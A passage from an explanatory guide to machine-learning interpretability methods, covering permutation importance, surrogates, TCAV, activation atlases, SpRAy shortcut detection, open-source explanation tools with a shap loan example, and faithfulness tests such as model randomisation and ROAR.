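y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

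All ten features varied between 0 and 1. The researchers trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 examples at a time and ranked the features by permutation importance. When the features were independent, the ranking was correct for all three kinds of model. They then made x₁ and x₂ strongly correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. For the forests and networks, both features ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same weight as x₁ and x₂, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The ranking for the linear models remained correct.

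A simpler experiment shows why. The output depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁, so the data lay close to a diagonal line. Suppose shuffling x₂ moves a point from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). The correct output is still 0.9, but there are hardly any training examples nearby. A decision tree predicts the average output of the training examples in the same region, or leaf. The leaf containing the moved point may also include examples near (0.1, 0.1), so some trees in the forest predict a value close to 0.1. Shuffling x₂ therefore changes the forest's predictions and makes x₂ look important, although it has no effect on the true output. In neural networks, predictions in the corners with few training examples varied a lot from one trained network to the next, which can also make a feature look more important.

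Hooker and Mentch recommend three main alternatives. An analyst can take replacement values only from cases where the other features match, remove the feature and train a new model, or shuffle the feature and train a new model. In their simulations, all three methods ranked the features in the same order of importance. On real bicycle-hire data, temperature seemed important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, a paper from April 2026, reran the ten-feature test with restricted permutations and found that the restrictions lower the importance values.

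Hooker and Mentch judged permutation importance against the formula that generated the data, so their experiments are convincing evidence that it can misrepresent how the world works, but weaker evidence that it misrepresents the model. The forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, and permutation importance correctly reflects that.

The alternatives can also hide what a model uses. The model described earlier has two records of the same coin toss and uses only the first. If an analyst removes the first record and trains a new model, the new model can use the second and be just as accurate, so the first record gets an importance of 0. Matching the replacement values to the second record also gives 0, because the replacement is always identical to the original. Ordinary shuffling gives the first record a positive importance and the second none, which is correct for this model. Retraining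 is better for deciding whether to collect a feature. For auditing an existing model, ordinary shuffling is still useful if the analyst checks how many of the shuffled rows could really occur.

### Imitating the whole model

To make a global surrogate, an analyst runs the black box on a dataset, records its outputs and trains a readable model to predict those outputs instead of the true answers. This is also called model distillation. The surrogate could be a short decision tree, or an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results.

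Hooker and Mentch recommend additive surrogates as an alternative to partial dependence plots, because the analyst can fit them using only realistic inputs. They cite 2018 work in which such surrogates represented a model's overall behaviour better than combined local explanations did.

A surrogate's usefulness depends on how closely it matches the original model. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each equally often +1 and −1, the best additive surrogate for the model x₁ × x₂ always predicts 0. A decision tree that splits on the sign of x₁ and then of x₂ reproduces the model exactly. A measure of how closely each surrogate matches the model would show this difference, so an executive should always ask for one.

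Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the surrogate works the same way as the model. In the coin example, a surrogate that used only the second record would match the model's output on all real data but still give the wrong feature as the explanation.

### Testing a network for a concept

Partial dependence and permutation are little help with photographs. Nobody wants to know the average effect of the pixel in row 80, column 112. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to ask about concepts that people use, such as whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), works as follows:

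1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. The network need not have had a "striped" label in training.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, the numbers that the units in a chosen layer produce. Each photograph becomes a list of numbers, f(x).
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of lists. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept.
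4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra score h rises as the activations move a little way in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v
5. Calculate the TCAV score, the proportion of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Suppose a layer has only two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the zebra score for one photograph is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more "stripedness" would raise the score. If the gradient for another photograph is (−1, 0.5), then S = −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so more "stripedness" would lower the score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

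Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so a high score may mean nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time. They keep the concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, dots had seemed important for zebras, but the test eliminated them.

TCAV confirmed some expected patterns in two widely used image networks, such as the importance of red for fire engines. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender.

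A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the scores are faithful. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions in which different proportions of the captions were wrong. A network could learn to recognise the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it had learned, they tested it on pictures without captions. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture increased as the captions became less reliable, and so did its TCAV score. (They also found that people could not reliably get this information from saliency maps.)

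They then examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For the mildest form, grade 1, the network gave considerable weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which is consistent with this explanation. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on those aneurysms.

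TCAV has several weaknesses. The score counts only the sign of S, so a concept that raises every zebra score by a tiny amount gets a perfect 1. The gradients it relies on can be 0 for a saturated network even when the concept matters. The vector represents whatever distinguishes the example pictures, which may not be what the analyst had in mind. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, so the vector probably represented suits and ties. The most serious limitation is that somebody has to think of the concept first, so an analyst who never suspects that a network recognises horses by a photographer's label will not test for it.

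### Drawing what a network responds to

Feature visualisation produces a picture of what most strongly activates part of a network, without requiring a list of concepts. It starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation of a chosen unit, or of a direction such as a TCAV vector. Google's DeepDream made such pictures famous in 2015, and Lucid was a free package for producing them. Kim and colleagues reported that a DeepDream picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. Using 30 pictures for each of several concepts, they found that "arms" was the most important of these concepts for the dumbbell class, which supported what the picture had suggested.

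A network has too many units for anyone to look at them all, and units work in combination. In *Activation Atlas*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tried to show these combinations on a single map. Google and OpenAI published the atlas together on 6 March 2019. To build it, the researchers collected millions of activations from an image network and used dimensionality reduction to place similar ones close together on a flat surface. They then divided the surface into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and drew an image that would produce roughly that average.

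Carter and colleagues' atlas of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has recognisable areas for electronics, buildings, food, animal ears, plants and watery backgrounds. Each cell is labelled with the class that its average activation most supports, and larger cells combine more activations. A user could notice that watery backgrounds support a particular kind of boat or fish without having thought of water beforehand.

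The atlas is more useful for forming hypotheses than for confirming them. An average can hide differences between the activations in a cell, just as partial dependence hides differences between people. The labels come from a linear approximation of each average's effect on the output, so they don't prove that the network used the feature in any particular photograph.

### Sorting explanations to find shortcuts

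*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to discover unexpected strategies in models and then test them. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers looked for models that got the right answers in a similar way.

They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. The network was much better overall, but the network and the Fisher vector classifier were almost equal on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the right pictures first) of 81.60% and 80.45% respectively.

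Relevance maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, showed that the network relied mainly on the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector model relied mainly on the bottom left corner, where a small text tag identified the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Apparently nobody had noticed this problem, although the collection had been a popular benchmark for years.

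The researchers first found the tag by looking at individual maps, which is slow. They then developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort the maps automatically. It shrinks every map for a class to the same small size, for example 20 × 20, and links each map to the ones most similar to it. The links form a table W, in which an entry is 1 if two maps are linked and 0 if they aren't. In its simplest form, the method then calculates:

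L = D − W

D records how many links each map has. L has one eigenvalue equal to 0 for each completely separate group. For example, if four maps are linked only in two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to 0 followed by a jump.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse images. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. In the last two, it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. SpRAy compares where the relevance falls, so it can split one strategy into two groups if the tag appears in different places. A person still has to work out what the groups mean.

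The researchers confirmed the finding by editing the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the Fisher vector model classify the car as a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps alone, because they show the tag's effect on the output and don't depend on whether relevance propagation is faithful.

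SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting maps from all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so they had padded wide pictures above and below by copying the edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the strips with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane score. Adding plain strips of a suitable colour to pictures of other objects raised it, and strips at the top and bottom had a larger effect than strips at the sides. The network did not rely mainly on the strips, but it might have produced many false alarms if used with a camera pointed at an empty sky.

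A shortcut is harder to find if a model uses it in every picture, because the maps may then form a single group, as they would for a sound strategy. The Fisher vector model, for example, recognised almost all boats by the water beneath them. When the researchers showed it a shipwreck on land, it predicted an aeroplane.

Later work supports the basic idea. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger collections by plotting its groups on two-dimensional maps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of them red. SpRAy separated the zeros that the model recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. The problem persists, and *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, describes medical models that rely on hospital identifiers and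 language models that pick up on patterns in prompts.

### From image networks to language models

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers later tackled this in large language models with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable idea. Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't require choosing concepts in advance, although someone still has to interpret the features.

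An attribution graph traces how such features influence one another as the model produces an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used these graphs to study the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". They then replaced the Texas features with California ones inside the model, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Like removing the source tag, this tested the explanation by changing the supposed cause of the answer.

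The researchers reported that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also describe a more readable replacement for parts of the model, and this replacement may work differently from the original. An attribution graph is therefore still a kind of surrogate, and its faithfulness needs testing for each prompt.

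## Choosing and running the open-source tools

Most people who used these methods in 2019 installed a free package instead of writing their own code. They gave it a model and some data, then read the chart it produced. The package had default settings for choices such as how to fill in absent features, and changing a setting could change which feature looked most important.

### What a user could install by the end of 2019

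Individual researchers wrote the earliest packages. Ribeiro released lime on 24 March 2016, according to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Version 0.1 of ELI5 followed on 24 November 2016, according to piwheels' *eli5* page, and shap's code repository was started no later than spring 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Companies followed with their own tools. The software company DataScience.com announced Skater in May 2017 (KDnuggets, 2017), and Google, Microsoft, IBM and Facebook all had tools by the end of 2019.

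| Package | Maker | First release | Works with | Data | Main methods in 2019 | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lime | Marco Tulio Ribeiro | March 2016 | Any classifier | Tables, text, images | LIME | BSD |
| shap | Scott Lundberg | By spring 2017 | Any model, with faster versions for trees and neural networks | Mainly tables and images | Kernel, Tree and Deep SHAP | MIT |
| ELI5 | Mikhail Korobov, Konstantin Lopuhin | November 2016 | scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, Keras | Tables, text, images | Model weights, permutation importance, LIME for text, Grad-CAM | MIT |
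| Skater | DataScience.com, later Oracle | May 2017 | Any model | Tables, text, images | Partial dependence, feature importance, LIME, rule lists | MIT |
| DALEX | Przemysław Biecek | 2018 | Any model, from the R language | Tables | Plots of feature effects, LIME, SHAP | GPL |
| Lucid | Google researchers | 2018 | TensorFlow 1 | Images | Feature visualisation | Apache 2.0 |
| iNNvestigate | Maximilian Alber and colleagues | August 2018 | Keras | Images | Gradient methods, layer-wise relevance propagation | BSD |
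| What-If Tool | Google | 2018 | TensorFlow and other models | Tables, text, images | Editing inputs, nearest counterfactual, partial dependence | Apache 2.0 |
| Alibi | Seldon | 2019 | Any model for some methods, TensorFlow for others | Tables, text, images | Anchors, CEM, counterfactuals | Apache 2.0 |
| InterpretML | Microsoft | 2019 | Python models | Tables | Explainable Boosting Machine (an interpretable model), LIME, SHAP, partial dependence | MIT |
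| tf-explain | Sicara | 2019 | TensorFlow 2.0 | Images | Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, pictures of activations | MIT |
| AI Explainability 360 | IBM | 2019 | Python models, Keras for some methods | Tables, text, images | Eight algorithms, listed below | Apache 2.0 |
| AllenNLP Interpret | Allen Institute for AI and colleagues | 2019 | AllenNLP | Text | Gradient methods, small changes that alter the answer | Apache 2.0 |
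| Captum | Facebook | 2019 | PyTorch | Images, text, tables | Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods | BSD |

The software used to build a model often determined which tool to use. A user with a PyTorch image network would probably take Captum, because iNNvestigate needed Keras and tf-explain needed TensorFlow 2.0. A bank with a model made of decision trees had good reason to choose shap, which included Tree SHAP. The What-If Tool suited people who didn't want to write much code. They could raise the refused applicant's income from 30 to 44 thousand in a browser and see whether the model's answer changed.

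The licences allowed free commercial use, but DALEX used the GPL, which required a company that distributed software built on DALEX to release its own code on the same terms.

Many of the packages overlapped, and some shared code. According to PyPI, Skater relied on DataScience.com's own copy of the lime package. If Skater and lime produced the same explanation for a decision, this was weak confirmation, because both had run much the same code.

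### IBM's comparison of nine toolkits

In September 2019, Arya and colleagues compared IBM's toolkit with eight others across six categories: explanations of a dataset, inherently interpretable models, local post-hoc explanations, global post-hoc explanations, explanations in the language of the person receiving them, and metrics for judging explanations. A toolkit got a tick for each category in which it had at least one method.

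| Toolkit | Ticks | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| AI Explainability 360 | 6 | All |
| Skater, H2O, InterpretML | 3 each | Interpretable models, local, global |
| DALEX, tf-explain | 2 each | Local, global |
| Alibi, iNNvestigate | 1 each | Local |
| EthicalML-XAI | 1 | Global |

Only IBM's toolkit had a tick in all six categories, which IBM's researchers had chosen. One category, explanations in the recipient's language, described a single method that IBM researchers had published that year. The comparison left out lime and shap, probably the two best-known packages. A toolkit also got the same tick for one method as for ten. IBM's toolkit got a tick for global explanations although, as the paper acknowledges, it had no method for plotting a feature's effect on the output. DALEX and Skater both had such methods.

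The table is a reasonable guide to how many kinds of explanation each toolkit offered, but it doesn't help readers decide which toolkit's explanations to trust.

IBM's first release contained eight algorithms:

- ProtoDash picks examples that represent a whole dataset or resemble one case.
- DIP-VAE learns high-level features from images.
- Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation (BRCG) learns a short rule, such as "refuse if A and B, or if C".
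- Generalized Linear Rule Models add up weighted rules.
- Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED) learns from cases that come with a reason as well as an answer, and returns both for a new case.
- ProfWeight uses a neural network to decide how much weight each training example should get when a simpler model is trained again.
- CEM finds what was just sufficient for a decision and what had to be absent.
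- CEM-MAF does the same for complex images, using attributes that people recognise.

Several of these train a new model, so they are little use to someone who must explain an existing one. CEM, the paper's choice for the refused applicant Bob, generally needed access to the model's internals, and the toolkit supplied that connection only for Keras classifiers. A bank whose model was a random forest could use ProtoDash to find similar customers, but it couldn't simply run CEM to learn which features had led to Bob's refusal. LIME and SHAP, which could have done this, were added in version 0.2.0, according to Trusted-AI's *Releases* page. They brought the toolkit to ten algorithms by the time of the journal paper, *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020). The comparison had by then grown to fourteen toolkits, and IBM's was still the only one with all six ticks.

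The software also differed in places from the published research. The original BRCG needed an integer-programming solver such as CPLEX, which many users could not afford. Arya and colleagues replaced the solver with a beam search, which builds rules step by step and keeps only the most promising ones. On 15 datasets, the resulting rules were worse on average than the original's but better than those of earlier methods. The solver is also guaranteed to find a clause that improves the rule if one exists, while the beam search can miss it.

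TED needs data that records the reasons for decisions, and hardly any datasets do. The researchers therefore generated 10,000 imaginary employees with eight features each and wrote 25 rules for who might leave the company, such as not having had a promotion for a while. The number of the matching rule served as the reason. This let users try the method, but it did not show how well TED would work with the inconsistent notes of real loan officers.

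ProtoDash needs particular care. To help less experienced users, the toolkit adds a "feature importance" to each example that ProtoDash finds:

importance of feature j = exp(−|xⱼ − xⱼ′| / σⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the person's value, xⱼ′ is the example's value and σⱼ is the feature's standard deviation. If the refused applicant earns 30 thousand, a similar customer earns 40 thousand and the standard deviation is 20 thousand, income's importance is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The formula measures how alike the two people are without using the model, so even a feature the model doesn't use gets the highest possible importance, 1, if both people have the same value. Someone used to SHAP could easily mistake the number for the feature's contribution to the decision.

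### The two metrics

IBM's toolkit was unusual in offering metrics for judging an explanation. Arya and colleagues thought it was possibly the first to do so. They described its two metrics as proxies and human evaluation as the gold standard.

The first, called Faithfulness, replaces one feature at a time with a base value that stands for "no information". It records the model's probability for the original class after each replacement, then calculates:

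φ = −ρ(θ, p)

θ is the list of importances, p is the list of recorded probabilities and ρ is their correlation. Suppose an explanation gives three features importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and replacing them leaves probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The most important feature does the most damage when it is missing, the correlation is −1 and φ is 1. An explanation that swapped the first two importances would score 0.5.

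The second, Monotonicity, sets every feature to its base value, then restores those that supported the decision, from least to most important. The probability should rise each time.

Both depend on a base value that the user supplies, and choosing one for a loan application is as hard as deciding what counts as "nothing" for CEM. Faithfulness is also useless for the loan formula because it correlates two lists of only two numbers each, and the result is always 1 or −1 unless one list has two equal values.

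### Explaining one refusal with shap

A small invented dataset makes the steps easy to check. Suppose the bank converts its loan score to a probability of repayment:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − score))

A score of 1 gives exactly 50%, so the bank refuses anyone below 50%. The refused applicant's score of 0.3 gives 33%. The code below uses Kernel SHAP to explain the refusal. Its functions date from before 2019, and PyPI still documented them in late 2026.

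```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
import shap

# 1. The model
def repayment(X):
    X = np.asarray(X, dtype=float)
    score = 0.05 * X[:, 0] - 0.6 * X[:, 1]
    return 1 / (1 + np.exp(1 - score))

# 2. The background data
names = ["income", "missed payments"]
background = pd.DataFrame(
    [[15, 1], [25, 1], [55, 0], [65, 0]], columns=names)

# 3. One row to explain
applicant = pd.DataFrame([[30, 2]], columns=names)
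explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(repayment, background)
values = explainer.shap_values(applicant)

# 4. The chart
shap.force_plot(explainer.expected_value, values[0],
                applicant.iloc[0], matplotlib=True)
```

Kernel SHAP needs only a function that takes rows of data and returns predictions. To use a saved scikit-learn model, the analyst would load the file and pass the model's `predict_proba` function instead of `repayment`.

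The user chooses the **background data**, in this case these four people. When the program treats a feature as absent, it fills in their values. They average 40 thousand in income and 0.5 missed payments, like the bank's applicants as a whole. A real background would be larger, but each extra person requires more runs of the model. With 2,000 altered copies and 100 background people, the program runs the model 200,000 times to explain one decision.

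To explain the row, the program starts from the average prediction for the background data, 62%. It attributes −10 percentage points to income and −19 to missed payments, which leaves 33%.

A force plot shows features that raise the prediction in red and features that lower it in blue, with wider bars for larger effects. Here both bars are blue, and the one for missed payments is nearly twice as wide as the other. An analyst would probably tell the applicant in writing that missed payments were the main reason.

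**Change the background and compare.** The next table keeps the model and the applicant the same, and changes only the people he is compared with. (The figures are rounded, so the last row is a point out.)

| Background | Starting point | Income | Missed payments | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four people | 62% | −10 | −19 | 33% |
| The two the bank would approve | 88% | −31 | −24 | 33% |
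| The two the bank would refuse | 36% | +11 | −13 | 33% |

His income is his main problem when he is compared with successful applicants, but it counts in his favour when he is compared with other refused applicants. Each of the three rows gives correct Shapley values for a different question, and the chart looks much the same whichever question the analyst has asked.

Kernel SHAP's `link` setting lets users compare explanations on different output scales. By default, it leaves the model's output as it is. With `link="logit"`, Kernel SHAP instead explains the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). With all four people as the background, the starting point is now 0.48, and the contributions are −0.41 for income and −0.77 for missed payments. These three numbers add up to −0.70, which is the log-odds of 33%. The features stay in the same order, but the numbers are no longer percentages.

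### Mistakes that still produce a chart

Missed payments lowered the probability by 19 percentage points, but their value of −0.77 in log-odds is easy to misread as a loss of 77 points. The same change in log-odds also changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting point. Lowering the log-odds by 0.9 takes someone from 67% to 45%, but someone at 98% only to 95%.

This mistake is particularly likely with tree models. By default, shap's tree explainer gives log-odds for classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular tree package. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date its support for explaining transformed outputs, such as probabilities, to December 2018. The developers also found the conversion tricky. They fixed the starting point for transformed outputs a month later and were still fixing logit errors in Kernel SHAP in March 2025.

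An unsuitable background does at least as much damage. The Kernel SHAP example on PyPI uses the training data as the background, which is often sensible. But a bank's training data usually includes only applicants it approved, because the bank learns who repays only from people it has lent to. An analyst who follows the example therefore compares a refused applicant with approved ones, which in this case makes income look like the main reason for the refusal. If the bank wants to report a comparison with all applicants, it should use all applicants as the background.

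To save time, the package sometimes uses a random sample of a large background instead of all the data the user supplied. From May 2026 it logged a message when it did so, but at a level that Python hides by default. If the user gives the tree explainer no background, it uses the counts of training examples stored in the trees, which is a different calculation and can give different credits. Users also commonly summarise the background as a few cluster centres, but these might contain impossible values, such as half a missed payment.

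When a model predicts several classes, it is possible to chart the wrong values by indexing shap's output incorrectly. Older versions of shap returned a list with one table of credits per class, so `shap_values[1]` meant the second class. In March 2024, version 0.45.0 replaced the list with a single array, in which the same expression means the second person. The Kernel SHAP example that PyPI displayed in October 2026 still appears to use the old order. In March 2026, the developers added a note warning that the tree explainer's results for two-class models come in different shapes depending on the model.

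A difference between lime's and shap's bars doesn't necessarily mean that either program has made a mistake, because the bars describe different things. For tabular data, lime by default divides each numerical feature into four ranges. With the four background people above, it would put the applicant's income in the range from 22.5 to 40 thousand, and its bar would describe the effect of being in that range. The shap bar describes the effect of his exact income compared with the background.

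### What the tools left to the user

Few of these packages included a test of whether an explanation was faithful. In November 2019, shap's tree and neural-network explainers gained a check that the credits add up to the model's output. The check helps catch bugs, but every row of the background table would pass it, including the one in which a low income helps. The first version was too strict, so the developers loosened it a month later. In 2025 they were still fixing cases where rounding or an overflow made correct values fail.

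In October 2019, shap added a brute-force explainer that tries every set of features, which made a more demanding check possible on small problems. An analyst with ten features could use it to measure how far Kernel SHAP's estimates were from the exact values. This tests the calculation, but the analyst would still have to decide whether the Shapley values answer the applicant's question.

None of this requires new software. The most useful test is to change the feature that the chart marks as important and run the model again, which an analyst can do with or without the model-agnostic packages. If the refused applicant had no missed payments, his score would be 1.5 and his probability 62%, so the chart has at least identified a feature that affects the result. But the user has to think of the test, and the standard examples go directly from the credits to a coloured plot.

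### Where the tools stood in 2026

The shap package was still under active development in 2026, with version 0.52.0 released on 28 May and 0.54.1 in October, according to PyPI. It still had an MIT licence. The most relevant addition since 2019 is a way of hiding closely related features together. The developers introduced it in August 2020 to stop unrealistic inputs, such as husbands who have never married, from distorting the credits. It reduces the problem, but it calculates Owen values, an extension of Shapley values, so its numbers are not directly comparable with older ones.

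Continued development makes old explanations harder to reproduce. In July 2018, the main example on shap's PyPI page loaded a dataset of Boston house prices. The developers removed that dataset in 2023, so the example no longer runs as written. Bug fixes have also changed some results. In March 2025, for instance, the developers corrected SHAP values for missing data in tree models that used newer versions of scikit-learn. A bank should therefore record the package version and background data with each explanation it sends.

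lime had barely moved. Ribeiro released version 0.2.0.1 on 26 June 2020, and PyPI still listed it as the latest in November 2026. The repository was not archived when Ecosyste.ms checked it in May 2025, but nobody had changed the code there since July 2024. This doesn't make lime's explanations worse than they were in 2019, but users have to make the package work with newer versions of Python and other libraries on their own.

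Development of Skater had stopped even earlier. In June 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed its last release as more than five years old, so work on it had probably ended before IBM included Skater in its comparison.

ELI5 had no releases for almost three years after May 2022, then three in spring 2025, the last on 20 April. One of them added highlighting for the probability of each token in text from OpenAI's models, which shows how confident the model was in its wording but not what caused that wording. According to PythonFix's *eli5 0.16.0* page, the code last changed about ten months before June 2026.

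IBM's toolkit moved from the company's own GitHub account to one called Trusted-AI. Version 0.3.0 added methods for time series and plots of how the output changes as features vary, which partly filled the gap in the 2019 toolkit. It also let users install algorithms separately, because some needed conflicting versions of other software. In May 2026 the usual installation command still fetched 0.2.1, and users had to get 0.3.0 from the repository, according to PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* page. Microsoft's InterpretML also moved to its own account and kept its MIT licence, according to Ecosyste.ms.

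The most important licence change came in January 2024, when Seldon moved Alibi from Apache 2.0 to the Business Source License, under which companies need to pay to use new versions in production. A bank that used Alibi for its refusal letters had to pay, stay on an old version or switch to another package.

Tools tied to one framework depended on that framework being maintained. The Allen Institute archived AllenNLP, including AllenNLP Interpret, in December 2022. Lucid was never updated to work with TensorFlow 2, so running it now means recreating an old software environment. Captum's framework, PyTorch, remained in active development. In 2020, Facebook's developers added measures of an explanation's infidelity and sensitivity to Captum, so users no longer had to write those tests themselves. In 2023, the developers, by then at Meta, extended the package to attribute text from large language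 models to parts of the prompt.

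## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Anyone who has the loan formula can check an explanation against it, but nobody can do this for an image network with millions of weights. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if researchers knew which pixels mattered to a network, they wouldn't need a method to find them. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes, delete the features the explanation marks as important, try the explanation method on a model they have rigged, or alter the input very slightly. These tests have found real faults in explanations, although the tests are also flawed.

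### Scrambling the model

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, the map should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and drew new maps of the same pictures at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them. The network got more than 95% of the training labels right but did no better than guessing on new images, because it could only memorise the labels and had not learned any real connection between them and the pictures.

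Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, failed the first test. In the test with shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps did change, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

The Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers in an Inception network. But the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. The map would have looked much the same to a viewer, although it no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it.

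This happens because the method multiplies each pixel's distance from the baseline by an average gradient. Suppose four pixels have brightnesses of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the baseline is black, and the trained network's average gradients are 0.3, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. The map is then 0, 0, 0.2, −0.4. If scrambling changes the gradients to −0.1, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, the map becomes 0, 0, −0.3, 0.1. The same two pixels appear in both maps because the black pixels' distance from the baseline is always zero.

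Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in a picture without using the network. Some of the maps were strikingly similar to that output. They explained this for a network with a single convolutional layer. Pixels in a uniform area activate the same units and so get the same gradient, while pixels at an edge activate different units, so edges show up even when the weights are random. A person who sees the outline of a dog in a saliency map may then assume that the network based its decision on the dog.

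Passing these tests proves little. A program that drew random dots, using the network's weights as the random seed, would pass the first one.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing such a check may not prove much either. Images in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits contain nothing but the digit, so a trained network ought to rely on it and a random network may respond to it too. The two networks' maps could then be similar and both be correct.

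They therefore invented tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one would respond to. In one, they joined pairs of photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always labelled the pair with the class from the espresso's group. They trained a network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted both halves of the picture for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both methods also passed when the task was to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

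So Guided Backpropagation doesn't ignore the network altogether. The evidence is mostly example pictures judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, and it doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph whose map looks the same before and after training. But Yona and Greenfeld argue persuasively that the test is too weak for choosing between methods.

In 2024, Hedström and colleagues proposed two new versions to try to repair the test. One averages over noisy copies of the input. The other scrambles all the weights at once and measures how much more complicated the map becomes, so nobody has to decide how similar two maps look.

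### Deleting the important pixels

A more direct test is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But a photograph full of grey patches is unlike any in the training data, and that difference alone may cause the network to fail.

Hooker and colleagues measured how much this matters using ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The network normally classified 76.68% of test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images with 90% of their pixels replaced reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there but the original network couldn't use it.

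Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network each time:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Removing the features that a good method ranks highest should make accuracy fall a long way. The researchers first tested this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. When they did not retrain the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed, which is correct because the first 12 were uninformative.

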